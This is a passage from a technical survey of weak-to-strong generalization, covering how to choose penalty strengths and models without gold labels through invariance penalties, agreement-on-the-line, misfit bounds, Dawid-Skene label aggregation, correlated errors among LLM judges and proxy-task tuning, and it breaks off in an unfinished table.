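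Suppose that we treat the student's answer as the feature and that half of the true answers are "yes". Among the items that any one supervisor labels "yes", the truth is "yes" for 90%, so a student that gives the true answers has zero variation. A student that copies A answers "yes" on 100% of the items A labels "yes" and on 82% of those B labels "yes", so its variation is 18 points. A supplies 80% of the labels, so the copy's accuracy on the pooled labels is 96.4%, which is 6.4 points higher than the truthful student's 90%. The criterion therefore picks the truthful student if the weight on variation is more than about 0.36 times the weight on accuracy, and otherwise picks the copy.

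There is again a weight to set, and setting it amounts to choosing λ. If a researcher scores each student by its pooled disagreement plus r times the variance of its three rates, the score is the V-REx objective with r in place of λ. The student trained with λ = r therefore minimizes it. Scoring each student with its own λ doesn't work either. In the example, the objective is 3.6% at λ = 0 and higher at every larger λ, so this rule would always switch the penalty off. A score with a fixed r can still help choose when to stop training or compare training methods, because those choices don't have the same weight built into them.

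Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, fixed the weight by hand. They first proved that the two goals conflict. Let T(Δ) be the smallest mismatch between seen and unseen environments that a model can achieve while its error on the seen ones stays at or below Δ. Then T never rises as Δ grows, so pushing the validation error as low as possible can force the mismatch up. They therefore choose the model with the lowest value of

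$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{classification}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{mismatch}}$$

with α = 0.2. The mismatch is the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of feature values are. They consider only models whose classification loss lies between the 5th and the 50th percentile of the candidates, so the few models that fit the validation labels best are out from the start.

Lyu and colleagues tested the rule in DomainBed on twelve training methods and compared it with selection by validation accuracy pooled over the training environments. The new rule chose a better model for seven of the twelve methods on PACS, eight on VLCS and nine on the hardest Colored MNIST target. Averaged over the twelve methods, accuracy fell by 0.4 points on PACS and rose by 0.5 on VLCS and 1.3 on Colored MNIST. The largest gain on Colored MNIST was V-REx's, from 10.2% to 15.6%, still far below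 the 50% a student would get by guessing. On PACS, two methods lost about four points. They say that the best α probably differs between datasets and that they have no automatic way to set it.

Their rule has a more basic problem under weak supervision. The mismatch they compute depends on the model's internal features, which depend only on the inputs. If all the supervisors label the same items, the inputs are identical across environments and the mismatch is zero for every student. The rule then selects by pooled loss among the remaining candidates. Tang and Liu's score is undefined in the same situation, because both the numerator and the denominator of its ratio are zero. Only scores that use the supervisors' labels, such as calibration or the variation of Ye and colleagues, can detect differences across supervisors in this case.

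### Cross-validation with coarser labels

Toyota and Fukumizu's method applies when detailed labels exist in only one environment. Their example is a task with 300 species of birds, snakes and turtles. Naming the species takes an expert, but almost anyone can tell a bird from a reptile, so coarse labels are easy to collect in many environments. The model trains on the detailed labels from the one environment, with an IRMv1 penalty computed on the coarse labels from several environments.

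To choose the penalty strength, they split the data into parts, train on all but one, and estimate the loss in every environment on the part left out. In the environment with detailed labels they measure the loss directly. In the others they use the coarse labels, either alone (Method I) or with a correction (Method II). The correction relies on the fact that the probability of a species is the probability of its coarse class times the probability of the species within that class. If a model gives a picture an 80% chance of being a bird, and a 75% chance of being a particular species given that it is a bird, then its loss for that species is −ln 0.6 = 0.51, which is 0.22 for the coarse question plus 0.29 for the detailed one. Method II measures the coarse part in each environment and borrows the detailed part from the one environment that has detailed labels:

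$$\hat R^{e}=R^{e}_{\text{coarse}}+\sum_{z}P^{e}(z)\,R^{e^*}_{\text{detail}\,|\,z}$$

Here e* is the environment with detailed labels and $P^e(z)$ is the share of coarse class z in environment e. The score for a setting is the largest (worst) of these estimates over the environments, averaged over the splits.

They used it to choose the final penalty strength jointly with the epoch at which the penalty switches on. On a version of Colored MNIST with all ten digits as classes, where label noise again limits accuracy to 75%, Method II reached 61.8% and Method I 60.6%. Pooled validation reached 50.0%, leave-one-out validation 46.0% and oracle selection 65.7%. On a three-class set of ImageNet photographs the differences were smaller, with 66.6% for Method II, 64.1% for pooled validation and 67.3% for the oracle.

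These results make the rule look somewhat better than it is, because in both experiments the environments with coarse labels included the target. On Colored MNIST, the coarse data covered five colour patterns, including the test set's, and on ImageNet the coarse labels came from both the training and test collections. The experiments therefore show that coarse target labels can substitute for detailed ones, but not that the rule works without any target labels.

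Some weak supervision tasks have the coarse and detailed labels that Method II needs. A reviewer who cannot say which of ten kinds of mistake a proof contains may still be able to tell whether its final result is right, and several reviewers might answer that easier question fairly reliably. But coarse labels only reveal labeling errors that cross the boundary between coarse classes. Within a class, Method II relies entirely on the one supervisor who gave detailed labels, so if that supervisor tended to confuse two kinds of mistake in the same class, the error would carry over into the score. Method II also cannot be applied to yes-or-no questions, because they have no coarser version.

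### Supervisors have to differ in their mistakes

All of these scores depend on the environments being different, a condition that Toyota and Fukumizu state explicitly. Their proof that cross-validation finds the right penalty assumes that whenever a setting leaves a misleading pattern in the model, the pattern causes large errors in at least one environment. They tested this on artificial data by making one coarsely labelled environment more like the one with detailed labels and leaving another unchanged. The accuracy of the models chosen by Method I fell from 52.9% to 21.8%. Accuracy fell only from 52.7% to 50.2% with Method II, which needs a smaller difference, and from 59.6% to 57.5% with oracle selection. They add that separate environments need not have different distributions, and that judging whether they do is an open problem.

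Weak supervisors need to differ in a particular way, because some differences don't help. If they label different kinds of items, say one on medicine and another on law, their disagreement rates also reflect which subject is harder. Differences in overall accuracy make the scores less reliable, as the examples with a careless C showed. It helps when, for every mistake the student could learn, some supervisor doesn't make it and the remaining supervisors are about equally good.

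Every score that averages over three supervisors fails if two of them share a habit, as the example of A and B showed. The worst-supervisor score fails too if all three share it. Adding supervisors helps only if the new ones lack the habit. Three small language models trained on much the same text may be little more useful than one. A hand-written rule, a language model and a human expert are more likely to make different mistakes, though they are likely to differ more in accuracy.

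## Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

A researcher without gold labels can still measure how often models give the same answer, comparing students trained with different settings, a student with its supervisor, or the supervisors with each other. Accurate models tend to agree because they give the right answers, but models also agree when they make the same mistakes, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which has happened.

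### Agreement between students

Suppose a researcher trains the same student many times from different random seeds. The rate at which two of these students agree equals their accuracy if the truth is "yes" on 90% of the items to which 90% of the students answer "yes", and likewise at every other percentage. The truth then behaves like one more student's answer, so a student agrees with it as often as with another student. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, report that earlier studies often found this pattern when the test data resembled the training data.

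The condition fails when the students share a bias. On Colored MNIST, two students that classify by colour alone agree on every picture in every environment, though both are wrong on 90% of the target pictures. Two students that answer "no" to everything also agree perfectly. Students trained on weak labels can at best meet the condition with respect to those labels, so their agreement estimates how often they match the supervisor.

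Baek and colleagues found a relation that holds without this condition. They compared hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 benchmarks, each with familiar data, which resemble the training data, and shifted data, such as photographs with artificial fog. They measured how often pairs of networks agreed on each kind of data and rescaled the rates with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On many benchmarks, agreement on shifted data plotted against agreement on familiar data fell close to a straight line. The accuracies of the individual networks also fell on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

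The agreement line takes no labels from the shifted data, so it can stand in for the accuracy line. The simpler version of the method, ALine-S, has three steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the familiar data and on the shifted data.
2. Fit a slope a and an intercept b to these pairs.
3. Measure each network's accuracy on familiar data with correct labels, and convert it with the fitted line:

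$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy})+b$$

On fMoW, a set of satellite images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. It therefore predicts 75.2% accuracy on the shifted images for a network that is 80% accurate on the familiar ones, while the line fitted to the true accuracies would give 73.8%. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the shifted data. For each pair of networks, it sets up an equation for the average of their rescaled accuracies, then solves all the equations together.

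The table compares ALine-D with using the agreement rate itself as the accuracy estimate. R² measures how closely the accuracies follow a line, where 1 is a perfect fit. The errors are average differences from the true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shifted data | R² of the accuracy line | Error of ALine-D | Error of plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.999 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
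| New photographs (ImageNetV2) | 0.997 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.998 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.738 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 5.5 | 6.8 |

The method does worst on the last two datasets, where networks with similar accuracy on familiar data can have very different accuracy on shifted data. The agreement rates do not follow a line there either (R² of 0.424 and 0.226), so a researcher could detect the problem without labels from the shifted data.

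Baek and colleagues also applied ALine-D to checkpoints saved during a single training run, as in early stopping. Its estimates were off by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. On the task used earlier to illustrate PGR, an error of two points corresponds to 0.2 in PGR, so the method might detect a large decline during training but not identify the best step.

The main obstacle for weak supervision is the third step, which needs correct labels for the familiar data. If a researcher used weak labels instead, a student that matched 95% of them would have a predicted accuracy of 92.6% on the fMoW line, whatever its true accuracy. When the slope is positive, ALine-S also picks the same student as ordinary validation, because the network with the best familiar accuracy always has the best predicted accuracy. Baek and colleagues recommend checking that the agreement rates follow a line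 and, if they do, choosing the model that does best on familiar data. This check shows whether a change in the inputs alters the ranking, but it does not detect wrong validation labels.

The method might still help if supervisors were reliable on easy questions and unreliable on hard ones, because the easy questions could serve as the familiar data and the hard ones as the shifted data. Burns and colleagues describe this easy-to-hard setting as another way to study the problem. But Baek and colleagues' main experiments use new or corrupted images, so they don't show whether agreement still tracks accuracy when the questions get harder.

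Agreement is one of several ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu et al., 2024) lists two others, the model's own confidence and the distance between the training and test data as the model represents them. Neither avoids the problem with weak labels. A student learns its confidence from the weak labels, and if the supervisors all label the same kind of items the student will face, that distance is close to zero however bad the labels are.

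### Agreement between a student and its supervisor

Agreement with the supervisor is the held-out weak-label score under another name. To separate correct answers from copied mistakes, let p be the supervisor's accuracy on yes-or-no questions, u the student's rate of agreement on items the supervisor gets right, and v its rate on items the supervisor gets wrong. Then

$$\text{agreement}=pu+(1-p)v,\qquad \text{accuracy}=pu+(1-p)(1-v)$$

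Suppose a supervisor labels 80% of items correctly on a binary task. One student agrees with 95% of the supervisor's correct labels and 40% of its wrong ones, while another agrees with 90% of the correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones. Both students agree with the supervisor on 84% of items, but the first is 88% accurate and the second is 80% accurate.

Burns and colleagues used gold labels to measure u and v separately, and found that their confidence loss lowered agreement mainly by lowering v. The student in a few settings matched the gold labels more often than it matched the supervisor's labels it had trained on. In initial experiments with artificial supervisors, students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate, and the confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate.

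Choosing the student that disagrees most with its supervisor is also unreliable, because a student loses accuracy when it ignores correct labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared students trained with the confidence loss to the same large models trained on gold labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. On test items that the gold-trained model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time. On items that the supervisor got right and the gold-trained model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had learned some things from the supervisor that gold-label training did not bring out. A score that rewarded all disagreement would penalize the student for learning them.

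Goel and colleagues also found that agreement before training predicts how much the student will gain. Their measure, CAPA, compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected if their mistakes were independent:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and positive values mean that their mistakes overlap. The measure uses the models' probabilities as well as their answers. The student gained more on tasks where it was less similar to its supervisor (r = −0.85), though accounting for the difference in accuracy between the two models reduced the correlation to −0.35. The result could guide the choice of supervisor, but not the choice of λ, because similarity is measured before training. Computing the measure also normally requires gold labels,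 because the expected agreement depends on the models' accuracies.

### Misfit and what it can choose between

Theorists call the student's error on its supervisor's labels the misfit. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain conditions,

$$\text{student's true error}\le\text{supervisor's true error}-\text{misfit}$$

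The student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount that the student disagrees with the supervisor's labels. The theorem is for numerical predictions with squared error. It assumes that the student can represent the truth, that any weighted average of two functions the student can learn is also learnable, and that training finds the function closest to the weak labels. The second condition holds when only the last layer of a network is trained.

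The proof is geometric. Each possible set of predictions is a point, and error is squared distance. Suppose the functions the student can learn form a horizontal line, with the truth at 0 on this line. The weak labels lie 0.3 to the right of the truth and 0.4 above the line, so the supervisor's error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Training moves the student to the point on the line closest to the weak labels, at 0.3. The student's misfit, which is its squared distance from the weak labels, is 0.16. Its true error is 0.09, which equals 0.25 − 0.16, because the student has dropped the part of the supervisor's error that it cannot represent and kept the rest.

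Charikar and colleagues used this to choose among students trained by different supervisors, picking the student with the smallest difference between the supervisor's error and the misfit. They tested the rule with eight supervisors of different sizes on a dataset about how well molecules dissolve in fats. It picked the best student, whose true error was 1.07 compared with 1.12 to 1.24 for the others, and ranked the rest roughly in order. The predicted errors were 0.04 to 0.17 lower than the true ones because a real student cannot represent the truth exactly and is trained on limited data.

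This rule uses the supervisor's error on gold labels. Choosing by misfit alone can select the wrong student. If one supervisor has an error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.20, and another has an error of 0.15 and a misfit of 0.10, subtracting misfit from error gives 0.10 and 0.05, so the student with the larger misfit has the weaker guarantee.

The rule also does not extend to choosing penalty strength or stopping time. A student that trains with a penalty or stops early is no longer the closest point to the weak labels, so the theorem doesn't cover it. With one supervisor, the supervisor's error is the same for every student, so the rule would pick the student with the largest misfit. In the geometric example, a student at 0 and a student at 0.6 both have a misfit of 0.25, so the rule predicts zero error for both. That is correct for the student at 0, but the student at 0.6 has an error of 0.36,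 which is higher than the supervisor's.

Later work relaxed some of the conditions without removing this limit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification with cross-entropy loss. When the student's functions do not satisfy the averaging condition, they study averages of k strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as k grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) subtracts a residual from the misfit, so the student is guaranteed to beat its supervisor only when the misfit exceeds the residual. It also criticizes earlier analyses for ignoring the statistical dependence that training creates between supervisor and student.

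### Majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model

With several supervisors, a researcher can combine their labels into one answer per item, most simply by majority vote, and score students against that. In the earlier example, where A, B and C are each wrong on an independent 10% of items, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. A student that is always right agrees with the majority on 97.2% of items, while a copy of A agrees with it on 91%. The always-correct student scores higher even when A supplies most of the training labels.

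A majority vote gives a careless supervisor as much say as a careful one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each supervisor's reliability from the votes alone. It treats the true answers as unknown and alternates between guessing them and estimating how often each supervisor errs:

1. Start with each item's share of votes as the probability of each answer. If two of three supervisors say "yes", the probability of "yes" is two thirds.
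2. Treating these probabilities as the truth, estimate how common each answer is and how often each supervisor gives each label when the true answer is "yes" and when it is "no".
3. Use these rates to recompute the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The third step uses the formula

$$P(y_i=c\mid\text{labels})\ \propto\ \pi_c\prod_j\theta^{(j)}_{c,\,\ell_{ij}}$$

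Here $\pi_c$ is how common answer c is, $\ell_{ij}$ is the label that supervisor j gave item i, and $\theta^{(j)}_{c,\ell}$ is how often supervisor j gives label ℓ when the truth is c. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, and the method estimates that one supervisor is right 95% of the time and two others 70%. If the first labels an item "yes" and the others label it "no", the product for "yes" is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855 and the product for "no" is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245. The probability of "yes" is therefore 78%, even though two of the three supervisors chose "no".

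The rates can be multiplied only if the supervisors' mistakes are independent given the true answer. Under that assumption, supervisors that agree often must be accurate, so the method can estimate their reliability without gold labels. If two supervisors share a bias, the method treats the agreement it causes as evidence that both are accurate.

### A mistake that every supervisor makes

Now suppose that A, B and C share a blind spot covering 10% of items, where all three give the same wrong answer. On the other 90%, each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. Each supervisor is therefore right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all items. Half of the true answers are "yes", and mistakes are equally common whether the true answer is "yes" or "no".

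The blind spot follows a pattern that the student can learn, while the other mistakes are random. Suppose one student is always right, and another, the copier, repeats the shared mistake and is right everywhere else. The first student agrees with each supervisor whenever that supervisor is right, which is on 81% of items. The copier also agrees on the blind spot, which raises its agreement to 91%.

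| Score | Truthful student | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| Agreement with each supervisor | 81% | 91% |
| Variance of the three disagreement rates | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement with the worst supervisor | 19% | 9% |
| Agreement with the majority vote | 87.5% | 97.5% |

Every score that uses the supervisors' labels either ties the two students or ranks the copier higher. The variance penalty is zero for both, so at every λ the copier wins by the ten-point difference in ordinary loss. IRMv1's gradient penalty is also zero for both if each student's confidence matches its rate of agreement. Group DRO selects the copier because the copier's worst loss is lower.

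Increasing λ also doesn't have the gradual effect seen in the earlier example. A student that copies a fraction q of the shared mistakes disagrees with each of the three supervisors on 19 − 10q percent of items. These rates are equal for every q, so the best q is 1 however large λ is. Leaving one supervisor out of training doesn't help, because the other two still teach the shared mistakes and the held-out one agrees with them.

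The Dawid-Skene model gives the same answer as the majority vote because it assigns the three supervisors equal accuracy. It estimates that accuracy at 91.1%, but the true figure is 81%. The model assumes that the supervisors make errors independently. Any two of them agree on 83.8% of items, which is how often two independent supervisors would agree if each were right 91.1% of the time. With three supervisors, the model fits the frequency of every voting pattern exactly, so a test of how well it fits the data would not reveal the problem.

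Matching the supervisors' true error rate, the approach described earlier, would select the truthful student here, because only that student disagrees with them on 19% of items. But a researcher who estimated the error rate with Dawid-Skene would look for 8.9% disagreement and choose the copier, which disagrees on 9%. More unlabelled items would not help, as Li and Cai proved for linear students, because the supervisors' disagreements give no information about an error they share.

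The copier is still better than its supervisors, with a PGR of (90 − 81) / (100 − 81), or 0.47. A researcher who could compute PGR might take this for ordinary partial success. Without PGR, the researcher would see a student with the best available score on every test.

### Training labels and selection scores

A shared mistake can reach the final student through either the training labels or the selection score, so blocking only one route is not enough.

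Training on the weak labels rewards the student for copying the mistake. A researcher might still get a student that avoids it, for example by stopping early or using the confidence loss. Suppose one of 20 settings produces this truthful student. It scores ten points lower on agreement with the weak labels than the students that copy the mistake, so a researcher who picks the student with the highest agreement will reject it. EleutherAI's stopping rule had the same weakness.

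Comparing the students with one another gives the same result. If the other 19 students are copiers, each copier agrees with most of the other students on every item, while the truthful student agrees with the copiers on only 90% of items.

Even a perfect selection score does not help if every candidate has learned the shared mistake. If 20 candidates had all learned it, using gold labels only to choose the best one would still give a model that is 90% accurate.

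Researchers might use a language model as a judge to choose between students, hoping that it is independent of the training labels. Goel and colleagues found that such judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. Nine judges marked other models' free-text answers without an answer key. A judge's scores correlated with its similarity to the model it was marking (r = 0.84 on average), and the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65 after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller model was right less often on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). A judge that shares the supervisors' blind spot will favour a student that has learned that blind spot.

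A supervisor without the blind spot can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the others. Suppose D is wrong on an independent 19% of items, and the researcher uses its labels only for selection, not for training. The truthful student disagrees with D on 19% of items and the copier on 25.2%, so a researcher who chooses the student that disagrees least with D will choose the truthful one, provided it is among the candidates.

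### Whether more varied supervisors solve the problem

An obvious remedy is to add supervisors until no mistake is shared by all of them. Suppose we add supervisor D to the example, and all four supervisors supply equal shares of the labels. The truthful student then disagrees with each supervisor on 19% of items, while the copier disagrees with each of A, B and C on 9% and with D on 25.2%. If we select by worst-supervisor score, we choose the truthful student. With the variance penalty, the truthful student's total loss is also lower than the copier's when λ is above about 12.

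Pooled validation still selects the copier, because its average disagreement is only 13.1%. Scoring against the majority vote also selects it, because A, B and C control the vote. Dawid-Skene can make matters worse. In a panel of A, B and D, each right on 81% of items, it would rate A and B at 91% because they agree with each other so often, and D, the only supervisor who could expose their shared mistakes, at 73%. When A and B say "yes" and D says "no", the model gives "yes" a probability of 97%, but "yes" is right only 61% of the time.

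Making D more accurate does not necessarily lead to a better choice of student. If D is wrong on an independent 10% of items instead of 19%, the truthful student's largest disagreement with any supervisor is still 19% (with A, B or C), but the copier's falls to 18% (with D). Choosing by the worst-supervisor score then selects the copier.

These examples assume that someone can find a D. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent a varied panel of language models really is. The panel had nine judges from seven model families, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or neither, and the gold label was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong, averaged the correlation between the judges' errors over all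 pairs, and converted it into a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here k is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. The supervisors in the blind-spot example have a correlation of 0.47, which is higher than the judges' average but within the range that Kohli found for individual pairs of judges (0.16 to 0.60).

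All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of them, all nine gave the same wrong answer. No score built from this panel's votes could correct those items. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right on nearly all of them.

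Kohli repeated the study on two more sets of sentence pairs, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two chatbot answers. The last row of the table estimates how accurate the majority vote would be if the judges had kept their individual error patterns but made their mistakes independently.

| | MNLI (main dataset) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
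| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Dawid-Skene improved on the majority vote on one dataset, did slightly worse on two, and made no difference on RewardBench. Even weighting the judges by their accuracy on gold labels gained at most 0.2 points. The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four datasets, but identifying that judge requires gold labels.

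Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation only 0.05 higher than pairs from different families, and the three most similar pairs each had judges from different families. A panel of the best judge from each family was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the full panel of nine. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation.

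Some of this overlap may come from ambiguous items, where the gold label is only the most common human opinion. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually accurate. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models from other developers, and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. An early analysis suggested that using a different network architecture may not be enough to prevent this. If this trend continues, replacing weak supervisors with better ones would reduce their mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes would be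 common to all of them.

A different type of supervisor does not guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automatic grader, called a decision model. The two kinds made correlated errors, and the graders agreed with one another more than with the labels. In the blind-spot example, the supervisors likewise agree with each other on 83.8% of items and with the truth on 81%. On yes-or-no questions, supervisors that are equally accurate, better than chance and independent cannot agree with each other more often than they are right, so agreement above accuracy is a sign of shared mistakes, though detecting it requires some gold labels.

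People may be a better source of variety. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as labels from the nine language models. This estimate draws labels from the pooled answers of 100 people and treats them as interchangeable, so it cannot capture habits that particular people repeat from item to item. The gold labels were the majority answers of the same 100 people, so any mistake most of them shared would have counted as correct.

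## Tuning on tasks with known answers

A researcher can avoid scoring students on weak labels by tuning on a different task that has gold labels, the proxy task, and then using the same settings on the target task, which has none. Krueger and colleagues did something similar when they tuned a robot-control method on one simulated task and kept the settings for two others.

The proxy task is scored against gold labels, so a student gets no credit for copying its supervisors. The choice of hyperparameters uses no labels from the target task. The method assumes that the best setting for the proxy task is also a good one for the target task, and nobody can check this directly without gold labels for the target.

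### How a penalty strength can fail to carry over

The example with three supervisors shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose again that A supplies 80% of the labels. On the proxy task, each supervisor is wrong on an independent 10% of items. The best λ in the earlier table is 100, and the student is then wrong on 0.4% of items. On the target task, C knows less about the subject and is wrong on a random 30% of items. At λ = 100, the student now minimizes its penalized loss by guessing on about 79% of items, so it is wrong on about 39% of all items.

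The same mistake does much less harm in the other direction. If the proxy task is the one with the careless C, any λ between about 15 and 21 gives a student that is always right. A researcher who picked 18 and used it where all three supervisors are equally good would get a student that repeats about a quarter of A's mistakes and is wrong on 2.5% of items. In this example, it is safer to choose a λ somewhat below the best value for the proxy task.

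Some differences between the proxy task and the real task show up without gold labels. On the proxy task, where the supervisors are equally good, every pair disagrees on 18% of items. If C is careless on the real task, A and C disagree on 34%, so the researcher could tell that the tasks differ. Disagreement rates don't reveal a shared blind spot, however. In the earlier example, where all three supervisors give the same wrong answer on 10% of items, each pair disagrees on 16.2%. That task looks slightly easier than the proxy task, although each supervisor is wrong on 19% of items instead of 10%. No λ would help there, because the student that copies the shared mistake has the lower loss at every λ.

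### The tuning protocol of Burns and colleagues

Burns and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters of their methods on 8 of their 22 language datasets, using only the smaller student models. They then used the same settings on the other 14 datasets and on GPT-4. This tests whether the settings transfer to other tasks and from smaller students to a larger one. The test is not entirely clean, because they had also checked results against gold labels many times while developing the methods.

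The main setting they carried over was α, the weight that the confidence loss gives to the student's own answer, which was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For yes-or-no questions, the student's target probability of "yes" is

$$(1-\alpha)\,w+\alpha\,s$$

where w is the supervisor's probability of "yes" and s is 1 or 0, depending on the student's own answer. If the student answers "yes" and the supervisor is certain of "no", the target is 0.5 when α is 0.5, so the loss pulls the student towards indecision. When α is 0.75, the target is 0.75 and the student keeps its answer. The larger value therefore lets a student overrule even a supervisor that is completely certain.

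Burns and colleagues kept GPT-4 out of the tuning, so they presumably extrapolated its value of 0.75 from smaller students. With that value, the confidence loss raised the median PGR over the 22 datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. This is the best evidence that a setting can carry over to a stronger student, although the median includes the eight tuning datasets. The datasets are also alike in form, because Burns and colleagues converted them all to yes-or-no questions with about equal numbers of each answer.

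The same results show how tuning on small models could go wrong. When the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, the confidence loss did a little worse than plain training. A researcher who tuned α only on such pairs would have set it to zero and missed the large gain on GPT-4.

The loss has a less visible setting that depends on the balance of the answers, which is the threshold for turning the student's probabilities into answers. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". If only 10% of the true answers in the target task were "yes", this rule would mislabel at least 40% of the items, however accurate the student's probabilities were. Burns and colleagues say that for unbalanced tasks the share of "yes" answers should come from the supervisor's predictions, but that can reintroduce the supervisor's errors. The earlier supervisor that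 mislabels 40% of the true "yes" items and 5% of the true "no" items would put the share at 32.5% when it is really 50%.

### Methods that helped on one kind of task only

Burns and colleagues also studied chess puzzles and reward modelling, and no single method worked best on all three kinds of task. Bootstrapping helped most on chess. In this method, the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which labels data for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. Generative finetuning, which trains the student on the text of the chatbot conversations without any preference labels, helped most on reward modelling.

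| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR of plain training | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | About 10%, almost never above 20% |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Early stopping | On weak labels | None | None |
| Best method | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | Generative finetuning |
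| Effect of bootstrapping | Small gain | Clear gain | No gain |

The results for bootstrapping on language tasks and reward modelling come from preliminary experiments. Burns and colleagues explain why they differ from the chess results. On chess, plain training recovered much of the performance gap when the student was slightly larger than its supervisor and little when it was far larger, so several small steps worked better than one big step. On language tasks and reward modelling, PGR stayed roughly the same or rose as the size difference grew, so there was less to gain from splitting it into steps. This pattern might help predict whether bootstrapping will transfer to a new task, but measuring it there takes gold labels.

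Part of the confidence loss could not transfer to chess. Its rule that counts half of each batch as "yes" is practical only when there are a few possible answers, and the chess student has to write out a move. Generative finetuning could in principle apply to any task. It raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points on reward modelling, the only setting for which Burns and colleagues reported it, though they suggested trying it elsewhere.

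The method is also a setting, and here it was chosen using gold labels from each task. If a researcher had chosen a method on the language tasks and used it for reward modelling, the published gains on the language tasks would have been little help in predicting the result. Tasks could also differ in which of the two invariance penalties, IRMv1 or V-REx, works better.

### The confidence loss on other models

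EleutherAI set α to 0.5 in its replication on open models, where the confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. Its two significance tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079.

Counting wins alone would make the result look stronger. If the two loss functions were equally good, a given one would win on at least 16 of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time. Both of EleutherAI's tests also account for the size of each difference, so their weaker p-values imply that the drops on the other five datasets were larger than most of the 16 gains. This is a problem for anyone applying a setting to a single new task, because a setting that usually helps a little can occasionally hurt by a larger amount.

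The weak effect is consistent with the results of Burns and colleagues, who also found that the confidence loss had little effect at the corresponding model sizes. EleutherAI estimated these sizes by assuming that pretraining compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. Its student has 16 times as many parameters as its supervisor, and so about 256 times the compute, whereas the models of Burns and colleagues span seven orders of magnitude in compute.

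EleutherAI also looked for settings that would work across datasets for simple classifiers trained on the student's internal activations. One of these classifiers labels an item according to the k most similar items. On most datasets, its performance fell steadily as k rose above 50, but on some it kept improving. The best k therefore depended on the dataset, even though the models and supervisor stayed the same.

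*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports a larger change in results. It compares the confidence loss with plain training on three tasks and with two supervisors, using Qwen-14B as the student throughout and PGR as the metric. It describes α as a fixed weight, usually 0.5.

| Supervisor and task | Plain training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
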